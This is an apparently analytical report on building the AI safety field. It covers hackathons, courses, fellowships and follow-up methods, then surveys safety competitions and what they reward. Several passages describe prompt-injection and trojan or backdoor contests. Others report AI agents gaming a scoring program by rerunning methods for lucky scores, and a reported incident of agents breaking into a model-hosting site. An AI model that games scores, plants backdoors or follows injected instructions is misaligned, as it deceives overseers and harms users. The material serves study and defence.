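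The Bogotá organiser was more selective. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) reports that 179 people applied for about 40 places. The organiser asked each applicant for a specific problem and a first approach to it, gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety, and accepted about 60, expecting some to drop out. Thirty-three came on the Friday, and 25 of them submitted a report. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published safety work and nine had at most taken a course or read about the field.

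Bogotá's teams won two of the hackathon's six main prizes and two of its seven honourable mentions, while the Mexican hubs won none. Participant selection probably explains part of the gap, although Bogotá also had mentors available all weekend. An organiser who wants strong reports has a reason to favour people who already know the field, which leaves fewer places for newcomers.

A safety track at a general hackathon reaches people who would never apply to a safety event. Yixiong, who helped run Georgia Tech's AI safety student group, described one at a campus hackathon with about 350 participants. Sixteen teams (about 50 people) entered the safety track, but only six of their projects were solid, partly because teams could submit the same project to several tracks. He estimated that about 20 people had medium or high engagement with the subject.

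According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the group later found that about half of those who submitted to the track had gone on to take its introductory course or become engaged members. These actions are better evidence than a statement of interest, though joining a student group takes little effort.

Two interns at a startup incubator, Prince and Josh, wanted a different crowd. They and BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, held a 12-hour hackathon to find people who might start AI security companies. The interns advertised in AI safety chat groups, interviewed the most promising of more than 160 registrants, and kept the event to about 30 people. Nearly all of them must have been interested in safety already. The hackathon could still affect careers by turning researchers into founders, and the group was small enough for the organisers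 to follow up with everyone.

### Intentions on Sunday night

Most follow-up happens as the event ends. In Bogotá, 16 of the 33 people who came on Friday answered Apart's survey afterwards, and 14 of them (88%) said they were now actively trying to move into AI safety. The organiser advises taking this "with a pinch of salt". If none of the 17 who didn't answer was trying to move, the share would be 42%. Some of the 14 had probably been trying before they came, since the organiser had picked people with an existing interest.

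Ten of the 16 also said the weekend was at least five times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. But people are poorly placed to judge this counterfactual when they are tired and have just finished a project with new friends.

An older exit survey allows a rough check on such answers. In its early funding request, Apart reported that participants estimated hackathons had made them 9.15 percentage points more likely to work on AI safety. If that were true of all 5,000 participants, Apart's hackathons would have sent about 460 additional people into the field. Apart knew of 30 placements, including people who would have found safety jobs anyway. Even if it had missed two-thirds of all placements, the total would be 90. Some participants may still enter the field, but many probably overestimated how much one weekend would affect their careers.

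### How training programmes follow people up

Courses and fellowships can track participants more easily than hackathons can, because they have fewer of them and spend more time with each. BlueDot tracked the 342 people it accepted to its 2022 alignment course. Staff used the CVs, online profiles and career plans in their applications to estimate that 18 were already working on AI safety. In 2024 staff searched for all 342 online, sent a survey, and found 123 working on safety roughly full time, an increase of 105.

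Of the 105 people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had expressed no interest in a safety career. BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner.

This method improves on a count of placements by covering everyone BlueDot accepted, including people who ignored the survey. It also relies on plans that people wrote down at the time, so nobody has to remember in 2024 what they intended in 2022.

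There is still no comparison group. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and interest in AI and the number of safety jobs both grew over the next two years, so some of the 20 might have changed their minds without taking a course. Some of the 85 might also have given up on their plans without one, which would mean the course's effect is underestimated. BlueDot could learn more by looking up the roughly 108 applicants who did not receive an offer. They were probably weaker candidates on average, but if a quarter of them were working in safety by 2024, the course would look much less important.

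BlueDot's estimate can be used to roughly discount other counts. BlueDot credited itself with 20 of 105 new safety workers, or 19%. The same fraction of Apart's 30 placements would be about six people. In mid-2025 Apart had 26 placements in two and a half years, or about ten a year, and was raising $680,000 a year. If none of that money is credited to Apart's research, that is $65,000 per placement, or about $340,000 per additional person at BlueDot's ratio. The ratio could easily be wrong for Apart. Its director estimated that 30% to 40% of hackathon participants were mid-career technical people, who may be less likely than BlueDot's students to enter safety on their own.

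MATS, a selective fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, relies more on surveys. In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78%, or about 56 people, were working on alignment or on control of AI systems, some of them independently. The true share among all of the roughly 157 alumni could be from 36% to 90%, depending on what the people who didn't reply were doing.

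MATS also asked about effects that placement counts don't measure. Of the respondents, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though those words express very different degrees of confidence. One in ten said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. When MATS asked about harm, one person thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another felt out of place in the field and lost some interest in it. A hackathon could also discourage people, and organisers who ask only how satisfied participants were may never hear about it.

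A later survey had 123 respondents. MATS advised treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. The benefits alumni mentioned most often were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A hackathon can provide some of these, although a mentor cannot write much of a reference for someone they have known for 48 hours. Ryzhenkov expected his team's win to be a big item on his CV until he had something bigger.

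For one four-month extension, MATS added interviews about five months after the end and found that 75% of participants had published results in some form. An interviewer can ask what other offers a person had, which gives a better idea of what they would have done without the programme than a tick-box question does. Interviews don't remove the effect of MATS's selective admissions, however.

Several programmes can also take credit for the same person's career. Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, the student group that ran the hackathon track, reported in 2026 that more than 15 members had found safety roles in one academic year. Its main advice to other groups was to look for talent in the introductory course and to spend organisers' time on one-to-one conversations. A student might enter a hackathon, join the group, attend MATS and then get a job. Each organiser could truthfully list that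 student as a success, so adding up their totals would count one career several times.

### Comparing teams on either side of the line

Apart already collects much of the data it would need for a better study. According to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, more than 40 judges were to score projects at its April 2026 biosecurity hackathon on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, and the top-ranked teams would be invited to a fellowship. Those scores would allow a comparison of teams just above and just below the cutoff for an invitation, like the near-miss comparisons for Aletheia's Quest applicants and ELK entrants.

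The study would go like this.

1. Before the hackathon, the organiser records every participant's job, safety experience and career plans.
2. The organiser fixes a score above which teams will receive an invitation, keeps all the scores, and decides in advance which teams count as close to the line.
3. Two years later, someone who doesn't know which teams received invitations looks up everyone in those teams.
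4. The organiser compares the share working in safety on each side, with an adjustment for any tendency of higher-scoring teams to do better anyway.

The upper group should include everyone whose team was invited, even those who declined. Otherwise the organiser would be comparing only the keenest people above the cutoff with everyone below it.

The difficulty is the number of people. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

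people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the share in safety jobs without the support and p₂ is the share with it. If support raises the share from 5% to 10%, this gives

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430.

| Share without support | Share with support | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 0.6% | 1.2% | 3,900 |

With three people per team, 430 people on each side of the line would be about 143 teams per side. The average Apart hackathon up to November 2025 produced 11 reports, so perhaps three teams on each side would be close to the line. The organiser would need about 48 such events, more than Apart held in its first three years. An event as large as the Global South hackathon, which produced 216 reports, could contribute many more teams, but only if Apart had room to support the teams above the line. The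 Studio took 45 hackathon participants in roughly its first year. At that rate, it would need more than nine years to support 430.

The number of people needed is probably higher, because teammates' careers are not independent. Tice and Shahani met similar people, worked on the same project and could show employers the same result. If the correlation between teammates' careers were 0.2, a study of three-person teams would need 40% more people, or about 600 per group. Adjusting for scores would raise the number further.

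Organisers don't always follow the ranking. None of the projects from the two Mexican hubs finished in the top tenth of the Global South hackathon, yet Apart took a Mexican project into its fellowship. A study comparing people above and below a cutoff would have to record every such exception. People below the cutoff can also enter another hackathon the next month or apply to a different programme, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

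A large effect would be much easier to detect. If the fellowship raised the share in safety jobs from 5% to 20%, 72 people on each side would be enough before these adjustments. Apart could reach that number within a few years, or sooner if it pooled its data with other programmes. MATS is in a better position because it makes about 120 offers per cohort from ranked lists and keeps a waiting list.

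Even a successful study of this kind would measure only the effect of follow-on support, because everyone in it would have attended a hackathon. To measure the effect of the hackathon itself, an organiser would have to compare participants with similar people who did not attend. If attendance doubled the chance of a safety job from 0.6% to 1.2%, detecting the effect would require about 3,900 people in each group, more in total than Apart had counted by early 2026.

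A popular local hub could use a lottery to measure something narrower, the value of attending in person. If the Bogotá organiser had picked 120 suitable applicants and drawn lots for 60 places, the others could still have taken part online. With 60 people per group, the lottery could have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 5% to about 22%. If all 17 hubs had done the same, the groups would have had about 1,000 people each, enough to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. Few hubs are likely to have as many suitable applicants as Bogotá, so organisers would probably have to run the lottery at several hackathons and combine the results.

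## What competitions reward, and whether research has shifted toward attacks

Gray Swan's contests reward people for breaking AI systems, while most of Apart's hackathons have broader themes. The first table below lists 20 competitions from 2017 to 2026 to show how common each sort of task is. All of them accepted outside entrants and have public tasks and scoring methods. The list includes the largest contests of each kind described so far but only three of Apart's dozens of hackathons. It leaves out bug bounties, which have no fixed prize fund. This isn't a random sample, so small differences between the totals mean little.

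Two of the contests came from large technology companies. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a $10,000 contest to hijack an email assistant. Amazon's Nova AI Challenge had university teams attack or defend AI models that write code. The top defending team won $250,000, according to UC Santa Barbara, and the runners-up won $100,000, according to AIC FEE CTU's *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals*. The table leaves out any prizes for Amazon's attacking teams.

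Prize money is what the organiser paid, or what it offered if the amount paid isn't public.

| Competition | Year | Task | Scoring | Prize money | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 2017–18 | Theory | Judged | $60,000 | 99 entries |
| ELK prize | 2022 | Theory | Judged | $274,000 | 197 proposals |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 2022 | Detection, with one attack track | Automatic | $50,000 | 193 teams |
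| Inverse Scaling Prize | 2022 | Benchmark | Judged | $55,000 | 99 submissions |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2023 | Theory | Judged | $61,000 | 118 submissions |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 2023 | Strategy | Judged | $225,000 | 135 submissions |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | 2023 | Detection and attack | Mostly automatic | $30,000 | 188 people in the largest track |
| Deception detection hackathon | 2024 | Detection | Judged | – | 189 people |
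| SafeBench | 2024–25 | Benchmark | Judged | $250,000 | Nearly 100 submissions |
| Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge | 2025 | Attack | Automatic | $10,000 | – |
| Amazon Nova AI Challenge | 2025 | Attack and defence | Both | $350,000 | Over 90 universities |
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | 2025 | Attack | Automatic | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 people |
| OpenAI's Kaggle challenge | 2025 | Attack | Judged | $500,000 | Over 5,900 people |
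| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Reported 2026 | Attack | Automatic | $40,000 | 464 people |
| AI Manipulation Hackathon | 2026 | Detection and defence | Judged | $2,000 | 500+ people |
| Jane Street backdoor puzzle | 2026 | Detection | Known answer | $50,000 | – |
| ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge | 2026 | Interpretability | Mostly automatic | $150,000 | – |
| Predictive AI Evaluation Competition | 2026 | Evaluation | Automatic | None listed | – |
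| Indirect Prompt Injection Black | 2026 | Attack | Automatic | $300,000 | – |
| Swarm Alignment Hackathon | 2026 | Oversight and containment | Judged | $8,000 | – |

The totals differ a lot depending on whether one counts contests, money or people.

| Main task | Competitions | Prize money | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5 (25%) | $1,021,800 (40%) | 8,400 (81%) |
| Attack alongside detection or defence | 3 (15%) | $430,000 (17%) | 470 (5%) |
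| Detection, oversight or interpretability | 5 (25%) | $210,000 (8%) | 690 (7%) |
| Benchmarks and evaluation | 3 (15%) | $305,000 (12%) | 200 (2%) |
| Theory | 3 (15%) | $395,000 (15%) | 410 (4%) |
| Strategy | 1 (5%) | $225,000 (9%) | 140 (1%) |

The 81% is the least reliable of these figures because it combines counts of people, teams and written entries, six contests have no count, and OpenAI's 5,900 sign-ups make up most of the attack total. If we replace those sign-ups with the 600 reports OpenAI received, and assume three people behind every report, entry, team or university, attack contests would still have 52% of all entrants, though they are only a quarter of the contests.

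All five attack contests date from 2025 or 2026. The nine competitions that opened by mid-2024 had about $1 million in prizes, and none was purely for attacks. Attack contests account for 65% of the prize money in competitions that opened later. Two of them, OpenAI's and Indirect Prompt Injection Black, had $800,000 in prizes between them, and without them the share would be 28%.

Companies that build AI models paid for most of the attack prizes. OpenAI, Microsoft and the four AI companies that sponsored Indirect Prompt Injection Black put up $810,000 of the $1,021,800 total. Philanthropic funders paid for several of the other competitions. Open Philanthropy funded the AI Alignment Awards and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, and Schmidt Sciences funded SafeBench. This split makes sense because a developer can immediately use a successful attack on its own model, and has less reason to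 pay outsiders for a theory of corrigibility.

Ease of scoring probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Judged contests had about $1.4 million in prizes, nearly twice as much as the automatically scored ones, and the largest attack contest relied on judges.

### Why an attack is cheap to check

A contestant can show that an attack works with one example. For example, if hidden text in an email makes an agent forward a private message, the organiser can rerun the attack and check the outbox. But a claim that a defence is sound covers every attack anyone might try, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

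If contestants make 1,000 independent attempts against a defence and all of them fail, the organiser can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 0.3% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If a service faces a million similar attempts a day, as many as 3,000 could still succeed. The limit also applies only to attempts like those the contestants made, and attackers change their methods when the old ones fail.

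A claim that no defence will stop an attack is just as hard to check. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge illustrates this. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Contestants in three tracks had to say which networks contained trojans, what output a trojan would produce, or where in an image its trigger was. In a fourth track, they planted trojans in 200 networks and tried to hide them from the organisers' detectors. For the final round, the organisers made new networks using one of the best hiding methods, and contestants tried to detect the trojans.

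Most of the scores were AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen network with a trojan than to a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gets 50%.

| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Predicting the output | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locating the trigger | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
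| Hiding trojans (lower is better) | Highest detector AUROC | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

New detectors therefore easily found the hidden trojans on which the old detectors had performed close to chance. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan's success in fooling existing detectors is not a strong assurance that it would fool all possible ones. An organiser who had stopped after the hiding track would have concluded the opposite, even though the scores were accurate.

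The hiding track's metric also had a flaw. Contestants could improve their score by pushing two of the detectors below 50%. But a detector that does worse than guessing is still informative, because a defender can reverse its answers. All the winning methods beat the baseline even after the organisers took this into account.

Attacks are easy to check only when success is concrete, and whether a model has given a harmful answer is a matter of judgement. In the red-teaming track of the 2023 challenge, contestants tried to make a language model behave in forbidden ways. Manual evaluation determined the final order of the top ten, according to Mazeika (2023) in *TDC 2023 Update*. Amazon also used expert annotators, alongside code-analysis software.

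### Planting the answer

Organisers can make detection almost as easy to score as attack by planting the flaw themselves, but this takes more preparation. For the 2022 challenge, the organisers trained 8,000 networks.

Jane Street's puzzle of February 2026 used the same idea on a larger scale. The trading firm planted backdoors in three language models, and contestants had to find the triggers. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, each model had 671 billion parameters and the training apparently took 20,000 hours of GPU time. At an assumed $2 an hour, the training would have cost $40,000, nearly as much as the prize fund. Contestants could query the models online and download the weights, but *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* points out that an average user couldn't run models that large.

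In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports from the firm's later update that about 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model. Three people fully solved the first of the main models, whose trigger was a starting grid for Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation played on squares. Nobody fully solved the other two. For comparison, 161 people won prizes in the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge.

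Several contestants found strange behaviour that Jane Street hadn't planted. In tushard's tests, the first model wrote code that checked passwords in plain text, a basic security mistake, when told that the year was 2025, and safer code when told that it was 2026. A developer would probably want to know about this if it held up, but in the contest it was a false positive. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same difficulty in separating planted triggers from accidental ones arose in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. Detection is easy to score when the answer is known, but the score leaves out flaws that nobody planted, which are often the ones that matter most in practice.

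Interpretability puzzles can also have known answers. In Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), people work out how two small models find the largest number in a list. In BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, they work out which of eight features a model represents in an unusual way, and how. These puzzles suit beginners better than a model that few people can run. But they don't necessarily lead to safety work. In a post about one of its own puzzles, *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?*, Jane Street remarks that people who can solve it may fit in well at the firm.

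### Paying for benchmarks and predictions

A benchmark contest pays people to build tests for others to use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls benchmarks the most common response to AI risks, so these contests could affect research for years after they end.

The Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models are more likely to correct the mistake. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that each entrant submitted at least 300 examples and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of a public model.

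A purely automatic score would have been easy to cheat. For example, larger models would almost certainly do worse on true-or-false questions with the answers switched. The organisers therefore paid people to check samples of the winning tasks, and they agreed with at least 98% of the answers.

The organisers offered $250,000 and awarded $55,000, as 11 third prizes of $5,000. No entry met the standard for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. Some of the model failures that won prizes were temporary. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on models trained with about five times more computation, and performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of them.

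The Inverse Scaling Prize could also count as attack work, because it rewarded datasets that each demonstrate a failure. But the organisers, McKenzie and colleagues, then sorted the winning tasks by probable cause, such as a model repeating memorised text instead of following the instructions in its prompt.

SafeBench also overlapped with attack work. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the Center for AI Safety invited benchmarks on robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications, and judges considered how clearly each one measured safety and how beneficial progress on it would be. Robustness drew the most submissions. Three of the eight winning benchmarks, which received $120,000 of the $250,000 in prizes, test how well models withstand attacks through hidden instructions, backdoors or jailbreaks. Two others measure how well AI can hack other systems. The remaining three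 cover models that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught, models' knowledge of their own situation, and biology lab protocols.

The prize money probably wasn't the main reason these benchmarks exist. Cybench, one of the first-prize winners, has 27 authors, so an equal split of its $50,000 would be about $1,850 each. The prize may have mattered more as publicity. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic and the US and British government institutes had used Cybench, according to the Center for AI Safety. The organisers said they wanted more unusual benchmarks in future, which suggests the open call brought in many familiar ideas.

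Stanford's Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, which closed on 30 November 2026, rewarded a different skill. Entrants wrote code to predict whether an AI system would answer a question correctly, without running the system. The score for each prediction was

(predicted probability − actual result)²,

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Always predicting 50% earns 0.25. This is as easy to score as an attack contest and has nothing to do with breaking models. Stanford AIMS listed no cash prize, but the promised authorship is useful to someone who wants a research job.

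Hackathons cover the widest range of topics. Apart Research's 2026 events covered manipulation, biosecurity, groups of AI agents, and how to tell autonomous agents from ones that people steer. Its *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) followed an incident in July in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The hackathon's four tracks were containing groups of agents, studying how they organise, strengthening the systems they use to communicate, and overseeing them. Teams could enter attacks, but most of the suggested work was defensive or explanatory.

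Competitions cover many topics besides attacks, but organisers put very little money behind some of them. The AI Alignment Foundation's *AI Alignment Hackathon*, due to start on 7 December 2026, has tracks on model psychology and "neglected approaches", among others, and offers online teams $2,000. The Swarm Alignment Hackathon had $4,000 for its main prizes and another $4,000 for a local round in Los Angeles. Indirect Prompt Injection Black had more than 37 times those two amounts combined.

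### Did researchers follow?

The Trojan Detection Challenges offered attack and detection tasks side by side, which allows a small test of what entrants prefer. In 2022, CodaLab listed 175 participants in the detection track and 66 in the track for hiding trojans. In 2023, the numbers were almost equal, with 188 participants in detection for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one, compared with 179 and 128 in red teaming. People could join more than one track, so these counts can't be added together. Hiding trojans also took a lot of work, since each entry consisted of 200 trained networks. Still, there is no sign in these counts that attack tasks draw people away from detection when both are offered.

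For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had made or reused datasets for red-teaming language models. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Twenty described red teaming as searching a vast space of possible prompts for ones that succeed, and they judged their work mainly by attack success rate, how much of the space they covered, and how varied their prompts were. The other two treated red teaming as detecting unacceptable content.

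The figure of 20 out of 22 doesn't show that the field has moved toward attacks. The researchers looked for interviewees by searching two websites for "red teaming", so everyone they found already did this work. The interviews are better evidence about what happens within red teaming. Nineteen of the 22 studied single exchanges with a model, although participants said longer conversations mattered too. Single exchanges are much easier to score, so the multitask theory predicts this sort of narrowing. It could also have happened without any contest, because researchers also need measurable results for their papers.

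One interviewee, a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore, first became interested in the subject through a red-teaming competition at NeurIPS in 2024 and then expanded the work into larger research projects. The contest clearly led to further research in his case, though he already had a background in machine learning. It doesn't seem to have made him want to keep writing attacks. He said the usual attack research was "all about rewriting prompts" and contributed little technically, and he preferred to work on training methods.

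The other interviewees had different starting points. One saw Reddit users sharing conversations in which ChatGPT explained robbery. Another was testing models against the EU AI Act's requirements. Others were extending their earlier work in reinforcement learning, and some wanted to repair models after finding their weaknesses.

Most of them had started around the time language models became widely available. Six had about two years' experience, and since the paper came out in April 2026, they must have started by April 2024, before any of the five attack contests in the table. The well-known attack datasets AdvBench (2023) and HarmBench (2024) are older too. Research on trojans also came before the Trojan Detection Challenge, since a US government competition on detecting them began three years earlier, in 2019. The large attack prizes of 2025 and 2026 can't have started a trend already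 under way, though they may have strengthened it.

Annual counts of safety papers by topic would be a more direct test. If the prizes changed what people study, the share of papers on attacks should have grown faster after 2025 than before, especially for hidden instructions to agents, where much of the prize money went. If the share kept growing at its 2023 rate, the contests would be an unlikely cause. A rise only in topics with prizes would be better evidence than a general rise, although sponsors may choose topics that are about to become popular anyway.

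There are at least three other reasons why researchers might turn to attacks.

- Demand from AI companies. Developers need to know how their agents fail, and they hire people and fund research to find out. The same need leads them to sponsor contests, so prizes and papers could rise together without one causing the other.
- Publication. A new attack with a high success rate is easy to describe and compare with earlier work. Universities had a part in 73 of the 107 red-teaming projects that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified, so academic incentives probably matter a lot.
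- Cost. A PhD student can attack a commercial model with little more than an account and a budget for queries. Studying the inside of a model as large as Jane Street's takes hardware that few students have.

A contest's organisers may also influence research more than its entrants do. Mantas Mazeika, who organised both Trojan Detection Challenges, led the work on HarmBench, a benchmark that tests models against harmful requests. Organising a contest with a red-teaming track may have shaped the benchmark, or the contest and the benchmark may have come from the same interest. Researchers who had never entered the contest later used the benchmark.

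### How attacks help defenders

The best argument for attack contests is that defenders use the results. Microsoft's contest tested several defences, both separately and all together, including text filters, a detector that examines a model's internal activity, and a second model acting as a judge. Contestants faced each defence on two different models, so the attempts that earned prizes also show which defences held up best.

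An attack that no longer works can still serve as a test. HarmBench contains requests that earlier models should have refused, and researchers can check whether a model trained with a new safety method refuses them. Rewarding attacks therefore does not necessarily hold back work on defence.

This depends on someone using the results. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues complained that many attack methods capture only narrow behaviours and don't scale, and was looking for ways to combine finding problems with fixing them. A second round for defenders would help, as in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where contestants had to detect the hidden trojans. Amazon's contest also paid defenders directly. Most attack contests leave the repairs to the sponsors, who have a commercial reason to make them but may not publish how they did it.

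### When AI systems do the scored work

Benchmarks also make some defensive work easy to score, and AI systems are already good at work of this kind. In an Anthropic experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small model out of the behaviour. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

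share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The final score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

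For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They submitted 30 ideas on seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

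The agents outperformed people by less than the headline numbers suggest. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed an average of 20% across six people, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best, whereas the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The number of attempts matters a great deal to a contest organiser, though, since a leaderboard rewards anyone who can try many things and keep what works.

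Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so human experience added little to this task.

The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they were more than tricks for passing the test. Models trained with them also generally did better than the untrained model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark instead of several, their methods didn't carry over to others. An organiser who wants useful results from an automatic score should therefore use several different measures and keep at least one hidden.

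Automatic checks still missed a decline in the models' ability to follow instructions, which fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error for its own test, so the program accepted it. If each result had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. That figure overstates the evidence because the tests shared the same 200 prompts and some of the same models, but a person looking at all ten results would still see a pattern that the program missed by checking each one separately.

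Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, which people can also do on a public leaderboard. In an earlier experiment, which Anthropic described in April 2026, Claude agents beat human researchers on a different alignment task. But the winning method had no effect on Anthropic's production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The later experiment went better in this respect. A weaker Claude model trained an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

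Contests with automatic scores will probably produce better solutions but fewer new researchers. A newcomer with a good AI agent may reach the top of a leaderboard without learning much about safety, and an employer can't tell from the ranking who understood the method. Entrants with money for more agents and computation also have an advantage, which makes these contests less open to outsiders who might otherwise stand out.

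People are still needed where no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans should choose or build the benchmarks, let AI agents search for promising methods, and then refine those methods. Contests could divide the work in the same way by paying people for new tests, as SafeBench did, or for explanations. Discretionary awards for understanding make up $30,000 of the $150,000 in the Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge. The center told contestants that it was less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by a language model. Judging explanations takes expert time, but the judges also learn which contestants can explain why their method works.

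## Evidence from prizes, hackathons and security contests in other fields

Studies of prizes, innovation contests and hackathons in other fields have far larger samples than are available in AI safety, and some had random assignment or matched comparison groups. But researchers mostly measured research output or contest scores, and rarely what participants did for a living afterwards. The results are therefore more useful for understanding research direction and behavior during a contest than for understanding careers.

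### Scientific prizes and the topics that grow after them

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) is the largest study of how prizes affect what researchers work on. It covers 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Jin, Ma and Uzzi linked each winner to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gave 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines, or about four per award.

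The study matched each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize. The matching used six measures, including papers, citations and the number of scientists publishing on the topic for the first time. The study then compared the two groups over the ten years after the prize.

| Measure, ten years after the prize | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics |
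|---|---|
| Papers | +40% |
| Citations | +33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | +25% |
| Scientists who continued to publish on the topic | +55% |
| New entrants | +37% |
| Highly cited scientists from the wider discipline | +47% |

About 46% of the new entrants were publishing for the first time, and the rest had worked on something else before. The implications for AI safety depend on how broad the topic is. If a prize made AI safety as a whole grow like this, nearly all the newcomers would be new to the field, but if it made a narrower topic such as corrigibility grow, some would be safety researchers who had dropped another safety topic.

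The gap opened in the first year after the prize and was still widening ten years later. At five years, it was between 17% and 30%, depending on the measure. If safety contests work the same way, a follow-up after one or two years would miss most of the effect.

Jin and colleagues rightly call the relationship non-causal. Prize committees try to pick important work, so they may recognise a topic that is about to take off before its growth shows up in the number of papers. Matching on past growth can't remove this problem. Jin and colleagues also tested whether grants that followed the prizes explained the growth. For 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, funding was about the same before and after the prize, and the prizewinning topics still grew faster, though other funders may have behaved differently.

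Results also varied a lot around the average. Only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matched topics, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This would make the study hard to repeat in AI safety. With 20 contest topics, a 60% rate would mean 12 outgrew their matches, and chance alone would produce at least 12 about a quarter of the time.

Unlike public safety competitions, most of these prizes honour completed work. Nobody enters, and other scientists learn from the award that the topic has produced something excellent. The organisers of an open contest announce a problem that nobody has solved, which is a much weaker reason to build a career on it. The closest match in AI safety is Harms's series of awards for existing work on corrigibility, although these have not had time to gain the prestige of a famous medal.

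Topics grew more when the prize rewarded recent research and when it belonged to a single discipline. Money mattered less, as a cash award predicted only 1.9% more growth in citations after Jin and colleagues controlled for the prize's other features. This fits what several winners of the AI Alignment Prize said about recognition.

Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which prizewinners tended to move on to new topics after winning. A topic can therefore grow after a prize even if the winner has left it. Someone who followed only the winners of a safety contest, because their names are public, could miss dozens of others who had taken up the problem and conclude that the contest had failed to keep people working on it.

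### Outsiders who solve posted problems

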